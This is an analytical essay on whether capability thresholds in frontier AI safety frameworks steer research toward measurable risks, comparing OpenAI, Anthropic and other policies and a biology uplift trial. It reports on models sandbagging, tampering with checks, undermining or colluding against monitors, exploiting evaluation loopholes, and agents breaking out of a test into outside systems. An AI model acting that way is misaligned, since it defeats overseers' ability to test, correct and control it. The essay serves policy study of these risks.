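# Do measurable capability thresholds distort AI safety research? The streetlight critique of frontier safety frameworks

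## The charge and the terms it uses

The streetlight effect is a bias toward searching where looking is easy rather than where the thing sought is likely to be. The name comes from a joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight, then asks whether he is sure he dropped them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but the light is better here. *Joke*, a post by O'Toole (2013) to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces a version to the Boston Herald of 24 May 1924. In that version, the man lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue but is searching for it in Copley Square.

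The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the streetlight joke into the philosophy of science in 1964, in *The Conduct of Inquiry*, and called it "the principle of the drunkard's search". He thought the habit of searching where the light is best spoiled much work in the behavioural sciences and in the philosophy of those sciences, where people refined formal models of scientific reasoning without asking whether the models helped anyone understand how scientists reason in practice. Noam Chomsky later told the same story more forgivingly, saying that scientists look under the lamp because they have no other choice.

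Frontier safety frameworks are published policies in which developers of the most capable AI models set out which severe risks they test for and what precautions the results require. The streetlight charge is that safety effort goes where developers can measure risk rather than where risk is greatest, and critics hold the frameworks partly to blame. Testers can measure risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks by giving a model tasks in those fields and scoring its answers. It is much harder to measure whether a model has goals its developers never intended, or whether people are slowly losing influence as AI systems take over their roles.

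The streetlight image is also used in AI safety to make a different criticism. *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a talk on tests of language models, objects to questionnaires about how a model would behave in an imagined situation, because the answers are poor evidence of what an AI agent built on that model would do. That objection is to bad measurements, whereas the charge against frameworks would still need an answer even if all their measurements were good.

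### Frameworks, thresholds and tiers

Twelve companies published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where developers had promised to write them. The documents go by various names (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework), but they share a logic, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe as "if-then". If an indicator of risk reaches a stated level, then an indicator of protection must reach a matching level. If the developer cannot reach it, the developer should pause. (That is how a framework ought to work, in their view. They found that most of the twelve use phrases such as "may consider" when it comes to pausing.)

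The frameworks are no longer purely voluntary, so what they include or omit now has some legal weight. Signatories to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, and California's SB-53 sets fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks.

The "if" is usually a capability threshold, a stated level of model ability at which the framework requires stronger precautions. Suppose tests show that someone with no training in biology could make a known biological weapon with a model's help but not without it. (Researchers call the difference the model makes "uplift".) The model has then crossed the threshold, and the developer must add safeguards, such as tighter security to prevent theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

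A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, and only indirectly how much harm is likely. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast it with a risk threshold, which states directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might be that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but capability thresholds are the common practice. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found them in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

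Tiering means setting precautions in steps, each tied to a capability threshold. The clearest example is the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, which *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) analyses in detail. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use. Level 1 was for narrow systems such as chess programs. Level 2 covered the general-purpose models of the day, which might offer unreliable information about bioweapons. A model reached level 3 if it posed a substantial risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or showed a low-level ability to replicate autonomously. Level 4 was for models that exceeded the best humans in some key areas of concern, but Anthropic put off defining levels 4 and above in detail. The company committed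 to testing again each time the computing power behind a model grew fourfold. It has since rewritten the policy, and version 3, of February 2026, no longer contains the promise to pause unilaterally.

Kasirzadeh argues that this ladder works as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the developer observes other things (scores on weapons-related tasks, results from people trying to provoke bad behaviour) and infers a level from them. Such an instrument can misread the risks it covers. It can also miss a risk entirely, because a risk that none of the indicators registers will never move a model up a step, however large the risk is.

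### Misaligned goals and gradual disempowerment

Critics mostly have two such risks in mind. The first is misaligned goals, which are aims or dispositions in a model that differ from what its developers intend. Developers train a model by reinforcing outputs that score well rather than by writing its goals directly, so the result can match their intentions on the training tasks and depart from them elsewhere. A model rewarded whenever its code passes a set of checks may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the checks. The worry grows with ability, since a capable model with the wrong aims might hide what it can do during testing or work around its developer's restrictions. Frameworks tend to group this risk with abilities such as self-replication under "loss of control", but testing a model's abilities doesn't establish how it is inclined to act.

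Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over human roles. Firms replace staff with cheaper systems, and workers lose the bargaining power they had when firms needed them. Governments that get their revenue from automated industry have less reason to listen to taxpayers. This can happen without any model disobeying anyone, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

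Kasirzadeh similarly warns that automation across many domains could add up to a catastrophe even if no single system poses a catastrophic threat. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also lists gradual loss of control as a separate risk from sudden loss of control. Anthropic's first policy largely excluded both risks because it counted devastation as catastrophic only if it was "directly caused by an AI model".

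### Four linked claims

Pointing to both of these risks does not show that thresholds distort anything. The streetlight charge also needs a causal explanation, which has four parts: selection, pull, displacement and cost.

Selection is the claim that measurability decides which risks get thresholds. The best evidence for it would be developers giving measurability as their reason, and some do. OpenAI and Meta both list "measurable" among their conditions for including a risk. Cohere, a smaller developer, leaves out self-replication and other autonomy risks because, it says, studies of them lack mature methods and clear accounts of how harm would occur. A framework with thresholds for things that are hard to test would be evidence against selection. Google DeepMind's partly fits that description, since it covers harmful manipulation and reasoning that might lead a model to evade its controls.

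Biological weapons may instead have thresholds because they could kill a great many people, with measurability having little to do with it. One way to test this is to check whether developers also set thresholds for risks they consider severe but cannot test well. If they do, the selection explanation is wrong. The frameworks provide little evidence on this question. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four risk domains, and that most do not explain why they chose some and excluded others.

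Pull is the claim that thresholds attract effort. Evidence for it would be that staff, computing time and publications devoted to a risk increase after a company adopts a threshold for it, and increase more than at similar companies without one. If the increase came before the threshold, or happened at all companies at the same time, pull looks doubtful. Even the supporting evidence would not be conclusive, because the concern that led a company to write the threshold might have led it to fund the research anyway.

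Economists have studied a similar problem. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* combines a formal model with a laboratory experiment, in which revealing the value of one enticing project lowered participants' payoffs and led to fewer breakthroughs. More participants free-rode on existing findings, so they produced less new data. The paper also looks for this pattern among scientists researching the genetic origins of disease, using an instrumental variable (a statistical device for separating the effect of the data from the effect of whatever made people collect them). Good evidence for pull could take this form, but these findings aren't evidence about AI companies. The mechanism also differs, since a geneticist follows an attractive result, while a safety team has a test to finish before a release.

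Displacement means that effort on one risk is lower than it would otherwise have been because effort on another has risen. This is easy to misjudge from staffing numbers. Imagine a company with 100 safety researchers, 30 of whom study misaligned goals. Two years after it adopts thresholds, it has 200, of whom 40 study misaligned goals. Their number has risen by a third, but their share has dropped from 30% to 20%. If the company would have had 60 of them without the thresholds, displacement has happened. If the extra money arrived only because the thresholds created work to pay for, it hasn't, and the thresholds may even have helped. Better evidence would come from inside the company, such as researchers being moved off a project to meet a testing deadline, or computing time going to testing after another team had asked for it. Evidence that the two kinds of work draw on different people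 and budgets would count against displacement. For example, a virologist hired to write biology tests was probably never going to study the goals of neural networks.

The last claim is that safety is worse as a result. Displacement alone doesn't establish this, since the work gained may be worth more than the work lost. Even if misaligned goals are the larger danger, an extra month on biological safeguards might avert more expected harm than an extra month on misaligned goals, because people know how to make progress on safeguards. To confirm the claim, a critic would have to show that the lost work was more valuable at the margin. Nobody can observe that directly, so the evidence could only be indirect, such as serious incidents that trace back to a neglected risk, or research on such a risk that proved cheap and effective once funded. Evidence that such research goes nowhere for lack of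 methods would count against the claim.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so the argument as a whole is less likely to be true than any single claim. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24%.

That figure is only for this route, though. Thresholds can also do damage because people may take a passed test for proof of safety. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do, reliably forecast the abilities of future models, or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. If a company or government becomes less careful because a model passed such a test, safety suffers even if no researcher has changed what they work on.

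### How strong a charge, and who makes it

The same critic can mean different things by the charge. The mildest version is that frameworks have gaps, because some serious risks have no threshold or have one with little substance. This version needs none of the four claims, since a gap could be an oversight. A stronger version is that frameworks skew effort, which needs selection, pull and displacement. The strongest is that frameworks do net harm. That also needs cost, or the false reassurance just described, and the harm must outweigh the frameworks' benefits, including better security against theft. Evidence for the mildest version is therefore weak evidence for the strongest, though the two are easily confused.

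Outside raters make the mild version of the critique. Stelling and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, fault the companies for concentrating on predefined categories of risk and having almost no process for finding unknown ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade nine companies, found existential safety the weakest of its six domains. Yet it advises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, and Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Someone who accepts the stronger versions would worry that this advice, taken alone, improves the measurement of risks the companies already look for but does nothing to help them find others.

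Academic critics base the charge on theories of measurement and risk management. Kasirzadeh argues that the frameworks miss harms that accumulate or arise indirectly because they focus on single models and direct causes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, finds that safety practices often depart from established risk management. Among safety researchers, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with AI systems escaping human control, makes a similar but harsher complaint. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* holds that the frameworks fall short of even the basic standards of a mature industry, though it credits Anthropic with recognising that no test can be fully trusted to show everything a model can do.

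"Streetlight charge" is a convenient label for what these critics have in common, but some of them are measured and stop well short of alleging net harm. Kasirzadeh calls the frameworks a significant step and suggests, as one remedy, adding others that cover what they miss. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* calls evaluations valuable tools but objects to relying on them as the main guarantee of safety.

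The replies come from developers and from policy researchers who favour thresholds. Cohere's reason for leaving out autonomy risks amounts to one reply, that a company without sound methods has little to base a threshold on. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign-policy think tank, published a list of "tripwire" capabilities that would call for stronger precautions. Most of the entries are expected, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations and the automation of AI research. But the list also includes persuasion, with the suggested measure being the number of people who change their vote, or take some other specific action, per dollar spent.

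## How a risk qualifies for a capability threshold

The claim about selection is the easiest of the four to check, because the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) lists the conditions a risk must meet to get a threshold. If measurability decides which risks get thresholds, those conditions and OpenAI's reasons for leaving risks out should show signs of it.

### OpenAI's five criteria

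OpenAI starts from a broad assessment of risk, which draws on its own research and on advice from outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. When it concludes that a capability poses a real risk of severe harm, it may make that capability a "tracked category". Tracked categories are the areas for which OpenAI writes thresholds, and it tests for them at each covered release. There are three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). To join them, a capability must create a risk that meets all of these criteria:

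- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
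- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost. OpenAI suggests the tools available in 2021 as a baseline.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Measurability is the only criterion that describes the state of testing rather than the danger, so a risk can come to meet it without becoming any more dangerous. If someone published a reliable test for self-replication tomorrow, self-replication would become a better candidate for tracking but no more harmful. The criterion only requires OpenAI to measure abilities that go along with the risk, not the risk itself.

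OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed the criteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, credits Meta with the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. This requirement matters a good deal for slow harms, as the case of persuasion shows below.

A risk that meets all five criteria gets a threat model (an account of who or what could cause the harm, and how) and two thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if it could open up a new route with no ready precedent. At High, OpenAI must have security controls while it develops the model and adequate safeguards before it releases it. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified which safeguards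 would be adequate at Critical, so for all three tracked categories it required further development to halt at that threshold until it had.

Whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outsiders.

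A risk that doesn't meet the criteria may still become a "research category" if OpenAI thinks it could cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI then commits to developing the threat model, working on ways to measure the capability, and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The research categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. They have no thresholds, so a bad result in one of them doesn't by itself oblige OpenAI to hold a model back.

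The classification still has some effect. If a model has High cyber capability and is found to be able and inclined to undermine safeguards, OpenAI plans to require a case that the safeguards would withstand it. If a model is sandbagging, OpenAI plans to look for a way to draw out its real ability, or else assume a cautious upper bound. But OpenAI requires the case about safeguards only when a model has reached High or Critical in a tracked category, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

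OpenAI gives two reasons for making a capability a research category. Either the capability needs more research before anyone can measure it rigorously, or it causes no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. Critics who treat the research categories as a list of things too hard to measure overlook the second reason.

### Four risks put through the criteria

OpenAI publishes its overall verdicts but doesn't score each criterion. A tracked category must meet all five criteria, so its individual verdicts are easy to infer. An asterisk in the table marks a verdict that comes from applying OpenAI's definitions, not from OpenAI itself.

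| Criterion | Novice makes a known bioweapon | Automated cyberattack | Model undermines its safeguards | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes, by a long pathway* |
| Measurable | Yes | Yes | Partly* | No* |
| Severe | Yes | Yes | Only alongside another dangerous ability* | Unclear* |
| Net new | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes* |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Yes | Depends what the model goes on to do* | Possibly irremediable* |
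| Outcome | Tracked | Tracked | Research category | In neither list* |

Bioweapons fit OpenAI's criteria very closely. OpenAI divides developing a weapon into five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent, and tests what a model can contribute at each. An attack would harm many people immediately.

Cyberattack fits the net new criterion slightly less well, since OpenAI worries that a model at the High level would automate and scale up existing kinds of attack. It still qualifies because OpenAI counts a change in scale, actor or cost as new. That reading is reasonable (a thousand attacks are worse than one), but it shows that the criteria leave room for interpretation.

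Undermining safeguards might not qualify for a threshold even if the tests for it were excellent. OpenAI's examples include deception, colluding with oversight models, and planting vulnerabilities in safeguard code. Testers can give a model a sabotage task and see whether it succeeds, although that won't show whether it would try unprompted. But disabling a monitor doesn't injure anyone until the model, or someone using it, does something harmful with the monitor off, and OpenAI would count that harm under cyberattack or bioweapons.

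Gradual disempowerment, the example that critics care about most, might not qualify even if a test could measure it perfectly. People could lose most of their influence in a growing economy without thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it isn't clear that this outcome counts as severe harm by OpenAI's definition. The criteria also apply to one capability at a time, but disempowerment would come from many ordinary, useful capabilities and from how employers and governments decide to use them.

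A critic could answer that deaths and dollars are easy to count, so defining severity by them favors harms that can be measured. This objection has some merit, but it is a different claim from the original one, and better tests of models would not fix the problem it describes.

### Why OpenAI left risks out

The first version of the framework, from 2023, had thresholds for cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. The 2025 version removed some of these, and OpenAI explained each change. The explanations are better evidence of how OpenAI selects risks than the criteria are, because they concern risks it had already considered serious enough to track.

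Nuclear weapons are the critics' clearest case. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to the research categories partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. The danger is severe, but a private company can't run the tests. OpenAI had other reasons too. A bomb maker needs fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of classified expertise, and a chatbot can't supply the first two. So even with a perfect test, OpenAI might have concluded that a model makes little difference. Mowshowitz, who dislikes much of the new version, says he can accept this change because biological weapons are by far the biggest of the four threats.

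Autonomy is harder to classify. OpenAI split the old category into three parts. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category, while long-range autonomy (carrying out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction) and autonomous replication (surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources) became research categories. It said that the threat models for the latter two were "not yet sufficiently mature". This objection is partly about measurement, because testers who don't know how the harm would happen don't know what to test, and partly about plausibility, which requires a causal pathway. Mowshowitz thinks it is wrong on either reading. He notes that in the same week, a report on RepliBench, a new benchmark, had suggested that models were close to autonomous replication. He also objects to defending only against threats that one can describe in detail, an approach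 he expects to fail against autonomous systems in particular.

The treatment of self-improvement casts more doubt on the selection claim. OpenAI kept it as a tracked category even though its thresholds are among the vaguest in the framework, so it evidently cared enough about this risk to accept a poor measurement of it. A model reaches High when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. No standard test measures that. One sign that a model has reached Critical is that OpenAI can produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (say, four weeks) and keep this up for several months. Mowshowitz points out that at least three more generations could have arrived by the time anyone could confirm it. The other sign, a superhuman research agent, could come sooner.

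OpenAI removed persuasion altogether, so it is neither a tracked category nor a research category. OpenAI said that persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that many of its risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company will deal with persuasion by other means, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

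Neither reason has to do with measurability. Persuasion is not especially hard to measure, at least in its simpler forms. One way would be to count changed votes per dollar, as the Carnegie Endowment suggests. So the removal of persuasion is evidence against selection for measurability, or at least evidence that measurability does not explain every gap in the list.

Excluding persuasion may still have been a mistake. Mowshowitz accepts that part of the problem, but not all of it, needs a societal response. Under the 2023 framework, a model was Critical for persuasion if it could create content that would convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He doubts that society could cope with such a model even with advance warning. A sufficiently persuasive model might also convince its testers that it wasn't persuasive. He assumes that persuasion was really excluded because of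 the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He has some sympathy with that requirement, because harms that people can fix afterwards need less preparation. But he argues that persuasion could be irreversible in practice, since the people affected would no longer want to reverse it.

This is a good objection to OpenAI's reasoning about very persuasive models. It has less force when applied to the influence operations that OpenAI was already investigating, which the company can detect and disrupt while they are under way. The disagreement is about whether to set a threshold now for a level of ability that may arrive later. Mowshowitz thinks setting thresholds in advance is the whole point of a preparedness framework. For the same reason, he regrets the loss of "unknown unknowns", which the first version treated as a separate risk area. OpenAI can now add a risk only after identifying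 it.

If OpenAI's explanations are honest, measurability partly explains the nuclear decision and may partly explain the autonomy decision, but it doesn't explain the decision to drop persuasion. A company's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and persuasion research may have had fewer defenders inside OpenAI than biology did. But anyone who thinks measurability was the hidden reason for dropping persuasion needs evidence from outside the document.

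### Other developers' lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a very different list. Version 3.4, the ninth since 2023 and in effect since 8 July 2026, sets thresholds for helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, helping well-resourced teams make novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. It has no separate threshold for cyberattack, although that is one of the easier risks to test.

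The threshold for misaligned systems matters most here. A system crosses it when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals autonomously and by subterfuge, so that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. No test score marks this point. It depends partly on how people use the system, which is why Anthropic speaks of "capability or usage" thresholds. Anthropic admits it can't yet give much detail about which evaluations will show that a model has passed its thresholds, and asks for strong arguments instead. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) accordingly assesses misalignment through eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

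So at least one developer has set a threshold for a risk that it considers severe but cannot test well, which is a counterexample to the selection claim. This and the absence of a cyber threshold make a simple version of the claim hard to defend.

A weaker version survives, because measurability seems to affect what Anthropic does about a risk after listing it. For chemical and biological weapons, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic commits to particular protections whatever its competitors do, including classifiers that guard against misuse, access controls and security controls. At the sabotage threshold its commitment is to describe its models' capabilities and its monitoring. That is a commitment to disclosure, and much easier to keep. (Automated research is an exception, since it is hard to measure and yet brings a long list of work, including ambitious security projects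 and systematic assessments of alignment.)

Measurability also influences what Anthropic tests within a category. Its threshold for automated research covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development or AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the others, as the streetlight critique would predict. Its other reason, that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats, would probably justify this choice on its own.

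Anthropic has since declared, without a test result, that it has met this threshold. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold increase in effective computing power, from more hardware and better algorithms, two years of progress in one would bring about an 81-fold increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's amended share prospectus of 10 November 2026, in which the company says it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. A company can evidently declare a threshold met because of a forecast, even when it judges that its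 current model does not meet it.

Google DeepMind (2025) also lists risks that are harder to test, such as manipulation. In September 2025, it sharpened the definitions of its "critical capability levels" to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, adds "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons, so it fits the streetlight description best. xAI's framework of August 2025 also covered loss of control, for which it set a numerical limit on how often a model could lie in a benchmark of honesty under pressure. This shows that a company can attach a number to almost any risk if it accepts a crude enough proxy. The proxy is crude here because a model that seldom lies on a benchmark could still have aims that its developer never intended.

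OpenAI's list may soon change. In August 2026 the company was preparing a new model, Astra, that seemed likely to reach the Critical threshold for cyber. It was also dealing with the aftermath of an incident in which its agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. OpenAI still relied on the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached Critical. No replacement appears among the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November.

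In August, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. An incident showing that misaligned goals were a real problem was enough to prompt these changes, even though OpenAI had not made such goals a tracked category or found a better way to measure them.

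### What the law adds

Developers no longer fully control which risks they list. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers of the most capable models to address four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had dropped persuasion and had no tracked category for loss of control, apart from its coverage of self-improvement.

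OpenAI responded with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers all four risks and describes how the company meets its obligations under the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI published it on 28 May, adding that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The two OpenAI lists and Anthropic's compare as follows.

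| Risk | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI's own framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's framework for regulators, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Cyberattack | No threshold of its own | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| Misaligned or uncontrolled models | Threshold based on use and ability | Research categories | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
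| Manipulation | No threshold | Removed | Listed, but without tiers |

OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for loss of control. A tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted. A tier 2 model is roughly as good as an expert and can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

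OpenAI has now written tiers for a risk that its own criteria had left among the research categories, though testers may struggle to place a model in a tier defined by its ability to fool tests. Legal requirements changed in the thirteen months between the two documents, while the science of measurement was not obviously transformed. So part of the reason for the earlier omission was that nobody had required OpenAI to include the risk.

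By contrast, OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, which the law brought back onto one of its lists. It defines the risk and gives election interference as an example, but says it is still at an early stage in working out how to assess it. It also offers a reason it had not given in 2025, that monitoring a model after release may be a better defence than testing it beforehand. This comes closer to an argument from measurability, because a persuasive message does most of its damage through the campaign that spreads it, and a test before release can't observe the campaign.

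OpenAI also uses a much lower bar for severity in the document for regulators, where the risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The bar in the Preparedness Framework is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk could therefore be too small for that framework and still count for legal purposes.

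Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. If Calvin is right, adding a risk to the legal list may change less than it appears to.

The wider legal list still leaves out gradual disempowerment. The benchmark of deaths or damage refers to a single incident, and a slow loss of influence doesn't happen in one. It also falls outside OpenAI's definition of loss of control, the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, because people could lose their influence to models that obey every instruction. Harmful manipulation is the closest category, since it includes undermining democratic processes, but OpenAI has written no tiers for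 it.

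## How well biological and cyber capability can be measured

Critics who make the streetlight argument assume that some risks can be measured well. Their usual examples are biological weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI counts both as measurable. Testers can produce numbers for both, but a developer needs more than a number to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. For biology, the largest public experiment so far did not settle that question.

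### From a test to a verdict

Developers get from a test to a verdict in five steps, and each can go wrong.

- Threat model: the developer decides who might cause harm and how. If it worries about novices following known recipes, its tests may miss what a model could do for a trained virologist.
- Proxy task: testers can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so they choose a safe substitute, such as exam questions about viruses. The substitute may need different skills from the real thing.
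- Elicitation (the effort to draw out the most a model can do): testers give the model good instructions, tools and computing time. If they give it too little, the score will be too low.
- Score: testers count successes. Luck matters a lot when there are few attempts, and once every model gets nearly everything right, the test no longer shows which one is more capable.
- Judgement: the developer compares the score with a threshold that it has usually put in words. At OpenAI's High threshold, for example, someone has to decide whether a 40% better success rate counts as a significant increase in risk.

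Elicitation and scoring have also become harder as models have improved. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Scores can therefore understate a model's dangerous abilities or, if the model exploited a loophole, overstate them.

### Biology: exam questions and laboratory work

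The quickest tests of biological ability are sets of questions. The best models outperform experts on several of these, including ones about planning and troubleshooting experiments. But someone who wants to grow a virus must also avoid contaminating the cells and notice when they look unhealthy, and people mostly learn these skills by practicing or watching others.

An uplift trial measures the threat more directly by testing people instead of models. Researchers give the same tasks to people with and without a model's help and compare their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly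 assigned 76 to work with the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off.

The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to pipette accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes, and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included items they didn't need. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

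The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher rate.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a difference between the groups at success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

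In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with AI help is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose that 10 out of 100 novices could complete a task using the internet alone. With AI help, the best estimate is that about 14 would, but the number could plausibly be as low as 7, which would mean that AI help made them less likely to succeed, or as high as 26.

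There were other signs that the models helped a little. The share of people who succeeded at growing cells was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also split the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group succeeded. A novice who gets further in eight weeks may be more likely to finish eventually, and a real attacker might have longer than that.

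Why did models that beat experts on exams help novices so little? One explanation is that experts write the exam questions, in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. Elicitation was also weak by the standards of a safety test. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. (People who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so simply encouraging more use might not have helped.)

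The result doesn't show that newer models are safe. Even for the models of mid-2025, the interval includes a more than twofold improvement. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people are getting better at using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

The trial doesn't show that newer models are dangerous either. The main comparison showed no benefit, and the interval includes the possibility of no effect. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so even a large improvement would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon. One trial at one point in time can't establish a trend, so a developer extrapolating to the next generation of models would have to guess how fast the uplift grows.

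Knowledge tests in biology probably don't meet OpenAI's requirement that tests closely track the potential for harm, because scores on them were so far above what novices could do in the lab. Critics who say that biology got its threshold because it is easy to measure therefore give the tests too much credit, since biology is easy to test but that doesn't make it easy to measure.

### Cyber: a network to break into

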